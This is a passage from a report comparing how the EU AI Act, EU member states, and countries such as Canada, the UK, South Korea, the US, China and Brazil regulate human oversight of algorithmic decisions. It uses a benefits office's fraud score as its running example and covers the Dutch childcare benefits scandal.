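| AI Act, from December 2027 | Workers and their representatives | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, once transposed | How the systems work, and reasons for decisions | Yes, for suspension, termination and similar harm |
| Spain, 2021 | Works councils | Parameters, rules and instructions | No |
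| Germany, 2021 | Works councils | Plans to use AI, with an expert's help | No, but a council can negotiate one |
| Italy, 2022 and 2025 | Workers and unions | Logic and parameters of fully automated systems | No |
| Greece, 2022 | Employees and applicants | Parameters | No |

National rules for ordinary workplaces add a good deal to the AI Act on information but almost nothing on who makes decisions. Information is useful, particularly to a works council that can bargain with it, but an individual warehouse worker who learns the formula behind a dismissal can at best take it to a union or a court. A right to a human decision is also limited, because the person deciding may know only the worker's score.

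### Cost, trade secrets and 27 sets of rules

Employers object to the cost of human review, which depends on how many decisions need it. If a platform suspends 50 accounts a day and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 17 hours a day, which is slightly more than two full-time reviewers can do. A large platform can afford that. A start-up with a few hundred couriers will find it harder to provide the contact persons, evaluations and written reasons, even if it rarely suspends anyone.

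There is also some evidence that involving workers need not reduce productivity. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the technology's productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to establish this generally, especially since German employers are used to works councils.

The objection about trade secrets is stronger when workers ask for exact weightings. A competitor could copy them, and a dishonest driver who knows what triggers a fraud alert can avoid it. But workers can usually challenge a decision with much less information, such as the main factors and how they affected the case. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that a company invoking trade secrets must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Italy's blanket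 exception for trade secrets is hard to reconcile with this ruling where the GDPR also applies.

Employers have a good case that national rules are too fragmented. A logistics company has to explain the parameters of its management software to a works council in Madrid, negotiate with one in Hamburg, and inform workers individually in Milan and Athens, under different conditions in each. One EU law could reduce these differences. Yet BusinessEurope, the largest European employers' federation, has opposed new legislation, arguing that the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws already cover the subject. Aloisi and De Stefano reply that none of these laws covers every management tool in conventional employment. Shift-planning software can comply with data protection law and still set targets that workers can meet only by skipping breaks.

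### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission had not yet proposed an EU-wide law on algorithmic management by 9 December 2026. In July, it had opened the second phase of consultation with unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, which is to include a chapter on the subject. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 15 December as the date for the proposal.

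Leaked drafts would ban employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state. Two of the three drafts that Politico saw contain safety exceptions, which might allow a company to check whether a crane driver is falling asleep. For algorithmic management more broadly, Stanciuc reports that a draft would make member states responsible for keeping its use proportionate, in consultation with unions and employers. That would leave much of the work to national parliaments and do little to reduce differences between national rules.

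Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review and to hold employers responsible for software they buy from others. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because notice given shortly before installation comes too late to change much. Susanna Salovaara, who represents Finnish trade unions in Brussels, fears that the political climate will weaken the rules (Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026)). After the Commission makes its proposal, Parliament and the Council must agree on a text. If that text is a directive, the warehouse worker will have to wait for a national law, as most couriers are now.

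## Authorities, registers and impact assessments that check oversight

A refusal letter from the benefits office looks the same whether the case handler spent an hour on the file or 72 seconds. A court can rarely tell either, because it sees one claimant's file and not the handler's whole day. To check the handlers' work, someone has to inspect the office, or the office has to disclose how its staff use the software. The AI Act relies mainly on public authorities for these checks. The Netherlands, France and Spain had started requiring public bodies to assess, publish or explain their algorithms before the Act existed.

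### What an inspector could find

Each EU member state must have a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and the organisations that use them, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test certain products before sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a market surveillance authority can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to it.

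Claimants will seldom have such grounds, since they know only their own case. The office's logs are better evidence. If they record when a handler opens and closes each file, an inspector could quickly calculate the average review time. But the Act's requirement that logs identify the people who verify results applies only to remote biometric identification. The fraud-scoring system could probably comply even if its logs contained every score and nothing about the handlers.

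Supervision can also be split between the Commission and the member state. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, as published on EUR-Lex, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The exceptions include police and court systems but not benefits systems. If the office bought a fraud score of this kind, the AI Office would check whether the screen lets handlers overrule the score, and the national authority would check whether they are trained to do so.

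### Late designations

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced any authority. Seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight names, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

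By 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both kinds of authority, twelve had partly done so and six had designated none, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against late states. However, the Omnibus cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which also gave those states more time.

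Denmark shows how a count of designated authorities can mislead. The overview lists the country as complete because its national act took effect on the day of the deadline. But in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, digital minister Stage Olsen (2025) described the purpose of that act as supervising prohibited forms of AI. A second bill was to cover the other rules, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reported that when the EU AI Act's transparency rules started to apply in August, Denmark had no authority to enforce them. Johan Busse, chair of the country's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that someone who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The ministry promised to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the new parliamentary year.

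Denmark does enforce the part it has covered. In September 2026 its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced its first completed inspections (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). They concerned prohibited practices, so they would not have included an ordinary fraud score.

### Nine implementing laws

Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 72 authorities in 30 European countries and found that two thirds of the countries had divided supervision among regulators they already had. Ireland has designated 15 bodies. Specialised regulators know their own field, but a claimant may struggle to find out which one is responsible for a benefits office.

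The table shows nine states, mostly as they stood in the June overview. Germany's law took effect later, on 29 July 2026. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) summarises it as dealing with authorities, support for innovation and fines.

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a deployer that breaches its oversight duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but each state decides how far this applies to its own public bodies. The GDPR leaves states the same choice. Because several AI laws are still drafts, the column on fines shows what each state decided when it adapted its law to the GDPR. The draft AI laws of Germany and Spain seem to keep the approach each country took then.

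| State | Status | Main authority | GDPR fines on public bodies | Oversight duty of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | In force since October 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency | Allowed | Yes, for officials, judges, doctors and others |
| Hungary | In force | Minister for Enterprise Development | Up to 20 million forints | No |
| Denmark | In force, but only for prohibited AI | Agency for Digital Government | Allowed | No |
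| Germany | In force since July 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur | None | No |
| Spain | Agency at work, law in draft | AESIA | None, only a formal finding of a breach | No |
| Poland | Passed by the lower house in June 2026 | A new AI commission | Up to 100,000 zlotys | No |
| Ireland | Authorities designated in 2025 | 15 bodies, with a minister as contact point | Up to €1 million for most | No |
| Finland | In force since January 2026 | Several bodies, with Traficom as contact point | None | No |
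| Netherlands | Draft of April 2026 | Ten bodies, two of them coordinating | Allowed | No |

Only Italy's law adds oversight duties. The others mainly name authorities and set penalties, as the title of Finland's act on the "supervision of certain AI systems" suggests (*Laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta*, Finlex, 2025). More broadly, *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel now considers differences in enforcement a greater test for the single market than differences between national rules.

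Spain's draft law, presented in March 2025, adds no duties but suggests what the government takes seriously. The government's example of a serious infringement was an employer that uses biometrics to check attendance without any human supervision. The fine would be between €500,000 and €7.5 million, or 1 to 2 per cent of turnover. A public benefits office that left its fraud score unsupervised would probably receive a formal finding instead of a fine.

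Exempting public bodies from fines gives them less reason to correct problems before an inspector arrives. The usual defence is that a fine on a public body only moves public money from one account to another. It might also leave the benefits office with too little money for the handlers it needs. The authority can still order the office to change the system or stop using it, which may be more disruptive than a fine for an office with thousands of claims a month.

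### Are Italy's authorities independent enough?

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency answers to the prime minister's office, and the country's notifying authority, the Agency for Digital Italy, is also under government supervision. The European Commission had asked for more independent authorities when it commented on the Italian bill. In 2024 the Italian data protection authority proposed itself for the task, partly because it was already independent of the government.

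Italy can argue that the Act regulates how an authority uses its powers, not its position within the state. The GDPR is stricter on this point, since it requires supervisors to have "complete independence" and forbids them to take instructions. Italy's argument is weaker for AI used by the police, border guards and courts, because the Act requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees.

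Suppose the government has promised to save money by catching fraud, and an inspector finds that handlers at the benefits office confirm flags without reading the files. An agency under the prime minister's office would have to order a change that reduces those savings. It may well do so, but claimants have less reason to trust it than an authority that no minister can instruct. The objection is stronger in Hungary, where the market surveillance authority is a minister.

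### Equality bodies and ombudsmen under Article 77

Article 77 of the AI Act gives a role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities. Member states had to list them by 2 November 2024. Paolucci notes in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* that Italy missed that date. By June 2026, every member state had a list. Hungary and Latvia each have one such body, while Belgium, Germany and Spain each have 20.

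The Omnibus changed how these bodies get information. The original wording, reproduced in *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2024), let them request documents on high-risk systems themselves, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they must ask that authority, which obtains the material from the provider or the office if necessary. But the new text covers information as well as documents and is no longer limited to the high-risk uses in Annex III. The bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to question an office directly.

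If an equality body suspects that the fraud score flags too many claimants with foreign names, it can use Article 77 to get the technical documentation. If the documents are insufficient, it can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a test of the system. The test could show that the score is biased, but not whether handlers correct the bias or add to it. In a state that has not designated a market surveillance authority, the equality body cannot request a test.

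### Article 27: an assessment before first use

An impact assessment makes an organisation think about harm before it uses a system. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights. Companies that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

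The benefits office would have to describe:

- how it will use the fraud score, for how long and how often,
- which groups of people the score is likely to affect and what harm it could do them,
- how the office implements human oversight according to the provider's instructions, and
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The office then reports the result to the market surveillance authority. In similar cases, the office can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Since the Omnibus, it can also refer to its data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, or copy parts of it, where that assessment already covers the same points. This saves work, but the GDPR assessment may cover oversight only briefly, because it mainly concerns risks from the use of personal data.

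The oversight item requires only a description. An office could truthfully state that a trained handler reviews every flagged claim, and the Act does not require it to say how many claims that handler reviews in a day. The office must update the assessment when something in it changes, but doubling a caseload that the assessment never mentioned does not obviously count as such a change.

Article 27 also has a weak sanction. Deployers can be fined €15 million for breaching their duties under Article 26, but this fine does not cover Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

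### The Dutch human rights assessment

Since 2021, the Netherlands has had a more searching questionnaire, known by its Dutch initials, IAMA. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry. A team completes it together and should include lawyers, data specialists and the people who will work with the algorithm. The first part covers why the organisation wants an algorithm, the second the data and software, and the third what happens with the output. In the last part, the team assesses whether the algorithm infringes a fundamental right and, if so, whether the infringement is necessary and proportionate.

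The third part contains the questions about human control. The team has to discuss what role people play in decisions based on the algorithm's output and what enables them to play it. It also has to say whether the organisation has enough qualified staff to manage, review and adjust the algorithm. To answer accurately, a benefits office would have to mention its caseload, because a handler with 72 seconds per file cannot play much of a role in the decision.

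Under Article 27, an office takes the provider's instructions as given and explains how it follows them. An office using the Dutch assessment starts by considering whether to use the algorithm at all, so a team could conclude that ordinary random checks would be enough. No statute requires the Dutch assessment, however, so an office that expects uncomfortable answers can skip it. In 2022 the Dutch parliament asked the government to make it compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people or help to make decisions about them, but the government has so far mostly encouraged its use.

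Both assessments also depend on the office's own account. Before the first use, nobody knows how handlers will behave once several hundred flagged claims are waiting, and neither assessment requires anyone to measure that behaviour afterwards.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Much of the Dutch interest in such checks goes back to a scandal that happened despite human review. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk that they were wrong, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

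The tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay benefits. It could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

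The model was only one cause. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childcare agency. The law was also harsh, or at least officials and judges read it that way, and the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. An official who spotted a harmless mistake would therefore often have reclaimed the full amount anyway. Still, the scoring system is a clear example of one whose human reviewers lacked the information to disagree with it.

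### What the Dutch algorithm register contains

Parents and journalists had needed years to find out how the tax administration selected people. After the scandal, parliament and government wanted public bodies to be more open, and in December 2022 the government launched a national algorithm register that anyone can search online. An entry describes what an algorithm is for, which data it uses, how it works and the legal basis for using it. It can also link to the impact assessments.

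In one field, "human intervention", the organisation explains how people check the result and can adjust it. The benefits office might write that a handler takes every decision on a flagged claim. A journalist could compare that statement with what former handlers report, and a claimant's lawyer could quote it in court. But the field does not cover how often handlers overrule the score or how long they spend on a file.

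A register entry written in 2013 for the childcare model might have stated, correctly, that officials reviewed the riskiest applications, which would have reassured readers. The entry's list of data would have been more useful, because readers would have noticed nationality if the tax administration had listed it.

The register is far from complete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations knew of 433 AI systems that they used, were testing or had tried out, and that only 5 per cent of these were in the register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not assessed the risks. Some of the missing systems were experiments or harmless office tools, and organisations have added entries since then. But registration was voluntary, so an organisation could use an algorithm without listing it.

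The AI Act will add an EU database where public bodies must register their use of most systems listed in Annex III, with a summary of the Article 27 assessment, once the high-risk rules apply. Entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public. The benefits office's entry would be public, but it would contain only a summary of the office's own description.

### Notices in France

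In France, notice that an algorithm was used comes with the decision, so it also reaches people who would not look in a register. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this notice has been void. This sanction is strong by the standards of the field because the claimant wins without having to prove that the algorithm made a mistake.

A 2016 law also requires French public bodies with at least 50 staff to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. Together, these rules and the notice could show a claimant how much weight the software gave to a recent change of address. If the claimant asks for an explanation, the office should also have to say that a handler was involved, but not what the handler did with the result.

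The duty does not apply where disclosure would harm the search for or prevention of offences, and a fraud score is the sort of algorithm for which an office would invoke this exception. The French family benefits fund has scored recipients since the early 2010s to choose whom to inspect. Campaigners had to fight for the code of older versions, and in October 2024 a group of 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. An office can fairly argue that cheats could exploit a published list of risk factors, but it is hard to see how they could exploit knowing that a handler reviews, say, 400 files a day.

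### Publication duties in Spain

Spanish central government bodies must publish on their websites any resolution by which they automate a procedure. The resolution states how people can appeal and which measures protect their rights. A claimant would learn from it, for instance, that software refuses late claims. It would not cover the fraud score, because a handler takes part in decisions that use the score and the procedure is therefore not fully automated.

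A 2022 equality law is broader but weaker. It requires public administrations to promote transparency, accountability and low bias in the algorithms they use for decisions, where technically feasible. The region of Valencia's transparency law, from the same year, goes further by requiring public bodies to publish a list of the algorithms and AI systems that affect procedures or services, with an understandable description, the level of risk and a contact point for each. A fraud-scoring system must be listed even if a person reviews every case it flags, but the description does not have to cover the people who do the reviewing.

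### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a similar right throughout the EU. It applies if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, again except for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

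This right still applies when a handler signs the refusal, unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. A claimant could ask what the score was for and whether the handler had anything else to go on. If the office replies only that the score was high and the handler agreed, that is hardly a meaningful explanation, and the claimant has a good argument for an appeal. But a lawyer or a claimants' association would need to collect hundreds of explanations to discover that handlers agree with the score every time.

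The start date of the right to an explanation is not entirely clear. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the high-risk rules start only in December 2027, and older systems in public offices have until August 2030 to comply. A claimant refused partly because of an older system's fraud score may therefore wait years for an explanation under the Act. Until then, they can ask for information under the GDPR if the decision or the score counts as solely automated.

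### The BOSCO ruling

A Spanish court has given an outsider access to a computer program itself, rather than just an explanation of it. The program, BOSCO, checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details, and BOSCO compares these with government records. It applies fixed rules and does not learn from data, so it probably falls outside the AI Act.

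Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, found that the program turned down some people who were entitled to the discount. In 2018, Civio asked the government for the source code. Spain's transparency council granted it technical documents but not the code. Two courts also refused to grant access to the code, citing intellectual property and security risks.

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's code. It held that people must be able to check how a program works when it determines their access to a social benefit. The state's copyright did not outweigh this. The security risk did not either, partly because outside scrutiny can also help find weaknesses. The ruling concerns public information in general, so other bodies will now find it harder to defend refusing to disclose their code. They can still argue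 that a particular program, such as a fraud detection tool, is more sensitive than BOSCO.

With the code, an outsider can find a wrongly programmed rule without waiting for hundreds of people to complain. This works well for BOSCO, where the rules determine the whole decision. If the benefits office's score comes from machine learning, the code alone would reveal much less, because the score depends on what the model learned from past claims. Civio would also need the trained model and probably the data, which contain medical details that the office may not publish. The code, model and data would still not show how handlers treat the score. An outsider would have to separately request the staff records and logs that show handlers' caseloads and the share of flags they overrule.

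## How countries outside the EU define human control

A Canadian federal office that wants to use software to score benefit claims for fraud must first assess that software, and the resulting score determines whether a human must make the final decision. In Britain, the rules depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, and in China, on whether the person affected objects to the automated decision. The EU AI Act does not govern what these countries' authorities do at home. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it lets each state decide how to supervise AI.

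### Canada's scored impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for the civil service, issued it as an instruction to departments, not as an act of parliament. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that it applies to about 97 federal institutions and to any system that replaces or assists an official's judgment, even if an official makes the final decision. The directive therefore covers fraud scores, whether or not they use AI.

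The directive does not cover software that only applies a clear statutory rule, such as a minimum age of 18. It also excludes systems that departments acquired before April 2020 and have not significantly modified. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute.

Before a system goes live, the department completes a questionnaire and publishes the results. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 questions on risk carry up to 169 points, most of them for the system's effects on people and the data it uses. The total, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the system falls into. The table uses invented points to show how the benefits office's software moves through the levels as the office gives it more power.

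| Level | Range | What the software does | Example score | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Puts new claims in order for processing | 35 points, 21% | Software may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Picks claims for a quick check | 70 points, 41% | Software may decide |
| III | 51–75% | Holds payment on flagged claims | 95 points, 56% | A human must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | Ends a claimant's benefit for good | 135 points, 80% | A human must decide |

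At Levels III and IV, humans must also be able to intervene at specific points before the final decision. The department's most senior official has to approve a Level III system before launch, and the Treasury Board has to approve a Level IV system.

The boundary between Levels II and III matters most, and an office can cross it without changing what the software does. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures that reduce risk. An office that earns at least 62 of these points (80 per cent) has its risk score cut by 15 per cent. The system's 95 points then fall to about 81, or 48 per cent, which moves it down to Level II. Under the directive, the software may then hold payments without any official involved.

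Some of the measures that earn points, such as audit trails and consultation, protect claimants, but it is odd that they can release an office from the duty to have a human decide. A department can also get a lower level because it does not know the answer to a question, since it then has to select the option with the lowest score. A second assessment just before launch should correct some of this.

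Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The draft amendment, published in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), keeps the distinction between Levels II and III, but at the upper two levels it requires humans to review the software's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

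Under the draft, departments would also have to record when a human overrides the system, and use these records to find and correct problems. If the final text follows the draft, Canadian departments will have to collect information that the Dutch algorithm register lacks. An office that keeps such records would almost certainly notice if its handlers never disagreed with the score. From Level II upwards, departments would also have to explain with each refusal how officers used the software's output.

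The directive creates no new right of appeal, although departments must tell people about existing ones. The 2023 version included a section on the measures departments could face under the Financial Administration Act if they did not comply, but the draft deleted it.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. According to Freshfields, the British version of Article 22 largely prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

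Most such decisions are now lawful as long as the controller provides safeguards. An online lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract or that the applicant explicitly consented to it. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health data. A decision that relies even partly on such data may be fully automated only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision has a basis in contract or law and there is a substantial public interest. The reform therefore changes little for a British office that pays sickness benefit, because its fraud score would almost certainly use medical information.

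A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling. If a claims handler refuses a claim mainly because of the software's score, this suggests that the decision was solely automated, much as it would under the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment.

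Ministers can also declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out reviews shorter than ten minutes, or to accept reviews in which a handler has 72 seconds per file.

For now, organisations have to rely mainly on guidance. The British data protection regulator published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI, an innovation office for London's councils, and the law firm Shoosmiths, states that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent. These criteria are sensible, but they do not specify how much time is enough.

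British law allows fully automated decisions in more cases than the EU's GDPR does, but its safeguards are more definite. The controller must inform people about every significant decision made by software alone, and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. This applies even when a statute authorises the decision, whereas the GDPR does not expressly guarantee human intervention in such cases.

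Police and intelligence services follow different rules. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. A human must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect does not have to request this and may not know about the decision. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer could have intervened, the decision is therefore not entirely automated, even if the officer never looked at the case.

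### Supervision of high-impact AI in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the most similar of these laws to the EU AI Act. It covers private companies as well as public bodies. It sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields such as health care, hiring, loan decisions and public services.

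Article 34 requires the businesses and bodies that develop such AI or offer services with it to manage risks, protect users, keep records and, as far as technically possible, explain results. They must also ensure that people manage and supervise the system. The article does not specify when the supervisor must act or what the supervisor must be able to do, so a benefits office could arguably comply by having one employee watch a dashboard.

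The sanctions are mild. A body that breaches Article 34 first receives an order to correct the problem, and it risks a fine of up to 30 million won (around €20,000) only if it ignores the order. The government also said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

Korea's data protection law is more useful for individuals. Since March 2024, it has let people demand an explanation of fully automated decisions and, if the effects are serious, refuse them. The right to refuse does not apply if the decision rests on consent, a contract or a statute. Neither right covers automated decisions made under the general law on public administration. That law lets authorities fully automate a decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion, much like section 35a in Germany.

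### What the US memo of 2025 kept and dropped

The United States has no general federal law on human oversight of AI. Federal agencies follow a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Dated 3 April, it replaced the Biden administration's version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A month before the new memo, researchers and civil rights groups had asked OMB to keep the older memo's minimum safeguards, in a letter that the ACLU (2025) published.

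OMB's 2025 memo applies its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for detecting fraud against government services. A system can qualify even if a human supervises it. The table compares the duties on human oversight and appeals.

| Duty | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
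|---|---|---|
| Train the people who operate the AI | Yes, including on automation bias | Yes, with no mention of automation bias |
| Oversee decisions | Identify those that AI may not take without additional human oversight | Ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Provide a fail-safe | Where immediate human intervention is not practicable | Where practicable and consistent with existing practice |
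| Have humans review the system | At least once a year and after major changes | Periodically, where feasible |
| Give people a human review of their case | Where practicable | When appropriate, with a chance to appeal |
| Provide other human oversight if no appeal is possible | Yes | No |
| Notify people of adverse decisions that result from AI | Yes | No |
| Let people opt out in favour of a human | Where practicable, but not for fraud detection | No |

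Losing the opt-out changes nothing for a claimant with a high fraud score, because the 2024 memo's opt-out already excluded systems used solely against fraud. Losing notice of AI use is more serious. The 2024 memo required this notice for decisions such as denying benefits or flagging a transaction as fraudulent. US claimants will usually still hear that an agency is stopping their benefit, since the Supreme Court held in 1970 that welfare recipients must get notice and a hearing first. But someone who does not know that AI was involved is unlikely to question the score.

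The trade publication MeriTalk wrote that the new memo "closely follows" the Biden administration's guidance, which is a fair description of features such as the chief AI officer that each agency must have. Oversight is weaker, as some commentators have said, though the right to a human review survived almost intact. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that merging the old categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one also narrowed the focus to systems with demonstrable, significant consequences.

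An agency can avoid the duties by concluding that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. The government's personnel office took this kind of approach to hiring in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), it advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not need the additional risk management. Yet OMB's list presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening or hiring. The personnel office's view therefore depends on whether the human evaluator has a real influence, which European courts also had to decide about Uber's reviewers.

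Agencies can also waive individual duties if compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. They must publish a summary of each waiver. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, and the memo does not cover national security systems.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the AI. FedScoop, a government technology news site, contacted 28 agencies after that date. The Labor Department, NASA and several others had met the requirements. Some agencies were still working on them or had reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

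Agencies may find it harder to staff human oversight than to complete the paperwork for it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" with a reduced workforce. The memo requires suitable oversight but does not set a number of staff or fund them. The public cannot enforce the memo because it creates no rights for anyone outside the government.

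### China and Brazil: the person has to object

Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse the decision if software alone made it. The law also applies to state bodies. Article 24 leaves control to the person affected, so a case that nobody contests may never reach a human. It does not specify what happens after a refusal, although a new decision by an official would be the obvious consequence.

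No Chinese citizen is known to have sued the government over such a decision. People may be satisfied, but it is at least as likely that they do not know software decided their case or see little point in suing the state. No court has clarified how Article 24 applies to the government.

A right to refuse automated decisions does not address the danger that officials will misuse an automated system, as happened in China's Henan province in 2022. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an app gave people a health code, and anyone with a red code could not travel freely and might have to quarantine. In April, several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' savings. When customers travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, many found that their codes had turned red although they had no known contact with an infected person. An official investigation found in June that local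 officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors. The authorities punished five officials.

Article 24 might well have covered red codes that software assigned from test results and location data, but at least on a literal reading it did not cover these codes, because people had decided on them. The officials overrode the system's output, which human oversight is supposed to make possible. The depositors needed protection from the people in control, such as a log of who had changed each code and why, and an independent body to check the log.

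Brazil's data protection law also leaves it to the affected person to request a review. Article 20 gives people this right for solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about credit. The original 2018 text required a human to carry out the review, but this requirement was removed before the law took effect, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. A bank can therefore use a second program to review the first program's refusal of a loan. In December 2024 the Senate approved a general AI bill with stronger rights to human review and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

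### Who is in control, when, and of what

| Rule | Who must be in control | At what moment | Over which decisions | Remedy for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Trained people whom the deployer appoints | While the system runs, with no fixed point in each case | Those made with high-risk systems | Explanation and complaint to an authority |
| Canada | An official, at Levels III and IV | Before the final decision | Federal administrative decisions that software makes or supports | Explanation and existing appeals |
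| United Kingdom | A person acting for the controller | After the decision, on request | Significant decisions that software takes alone | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | People whom the operator chooses | Not specified | Those made with high-impact AI | None of its own |
| United States | Trained agency staff | As suits the use, and again on appeal | Federal decisions based mainly on high-impact AI | Human review when appropriate, but no enforceable right |
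| China | In effect a human, if the person refuses the automated decision | After the decision | Decisions with major effects that software takes alone | Explanation and refusal |
| Brazil | Nobody in particular | After the decision, on request | Decisions that software takes alone | Review, which software may carry out |

Canada's directive specifies which decisions a human must make and requires the human to act before the decision is final. Article 14 is less exact on this point, which matters most to a claimant, and allows a supervisor to reverse a refusal after it has been issued. Unlike Article 14, the draft amendment would also require a record of overrides, which would provide evidence of what overseers do.

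British law is more specific than the EU AI Act about what happens after a claim is refused. It provides for human review, whereas Article 14 of the Act gives the claimant no right to it. The US memo also offers human review, but only "when appropriate", which lets the agency decide how often to provide it.

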